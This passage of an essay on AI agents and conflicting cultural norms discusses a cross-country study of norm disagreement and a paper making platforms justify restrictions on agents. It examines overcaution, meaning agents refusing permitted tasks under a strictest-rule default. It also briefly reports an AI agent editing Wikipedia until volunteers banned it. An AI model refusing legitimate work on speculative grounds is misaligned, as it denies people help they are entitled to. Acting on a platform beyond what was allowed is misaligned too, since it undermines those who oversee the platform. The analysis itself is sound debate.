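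Even accurate national averages would leave out disagreement within each country. For *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read scenarios in which a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference, then said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. In one scenario, a guest at a meal in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but guests are expected to wait for the host.

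Participants agreed with each other least when the scenario took place in their own country. One explanation is that people notice variety in their own group and rely on simpler ideas about foreigners. If so, a developer who asks outsiders about a country's norms will find more agreement than exists among the people who live there.

Borah and colleagues also tested whether models could tell which scenarios divided people. The best correlation was only 0.24, and telling a model the participants' country, age and gender didn't reliably help it match their answers. The models were mostly small, and participants had to choose between two options when in real life they could have compromised. But the finding is a problem for any agent that stores one rule per country. If 60% of a country's people think a guest may take leftovers, it isn't clear whether the country's strictest rule is the one held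 by the majority or by the other 40%. An agent that asks the owner doesn't have to know what the average person in the country thinks.

### Making the restricting party justify the restriction

Apart from asking, these designs treat a community's prohibition as sufficient reason to refuse. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, which concerns websites that block AI agents, puts the burden of proof on the platform that restricts them. It argues that people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, unless the platform can point to a concrete risk of harm. The evidence could be past incidents, or safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to happen.

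The restriction would also have to pass a three-part test. It must serve its aim, no milder measure can achieve the same aim, and its drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits. Acceptable grounds include preventing fraud, limiting server load and protecting the privacy of third parties. Speculative scenarios and the wish to keep out competitors probably don't qualify.

The paper is about platforms restricting agents, so applying its test to an agent's own refusals is an extension. Most refusals under the strictest-rule default would fail the test if it were applied this way. A ban on lending tools in a distant community is no evidence that lending this drill would harm anyone in this household. The agent would have to show that the chance of a violation exceeds something like the refusal threshold. The assistant could still withhold the neighbour's salary, because third-party privacy is an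 accepted ground. The owner's likely objection would be a reason not to lend the drill, but the test for milder measures would favour having the robot message the owner or fix the shelf itself.

This approach can miss wrongs that leave little evidence. A family may find it degrading when a machine hands out the family's belongings, but nobody will have recorded an incident or run a safety test. A large company can pay for an audit to defend its restrictions, but a community of a few thousand people probably can't, so its norms could go unprotected simply because nobody has studied them.

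Owners also object, more basically, that they shouldn't have to justify anything. Amazon and X argue that they own their infrastructure and may decide who uses it. American law gives them considerable support. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. The standard emerging in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity would require an agent to have permission from both the user and the platform. Because either could refuse any visit, this resembles a strictest-rule default on a small scale.

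*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* replies that it proposes changing the law, so existing precedent doesn't settle the matter. It adds that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which let users view a site in ways its owner didn't choose. Platforms present themselves as open and neutral, partly to avoid liability for what their users do, and the paper argues that they can't then dictate how people reach the content. Owners could still stop real harm. For example, after an AI agent began editing and creating Wikipedia pages in March 2026, volunteers flagged it and Wikipedia banned it. The paper considers the ban compatible with its principles.

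This reply is fairly persuasive for a large platform that invites everybody in, but much less so for someone's kitchen. The drill's owner never offered it to the public, and an exclusive right would be worth little if the owner had to prove harm before refusing to lend. The paper's principle also lets an agent do only what its user is already entitled to do. An agent working for the cousin could therefore collect the drill only if the cousin had a right to it, which the two families dispute.
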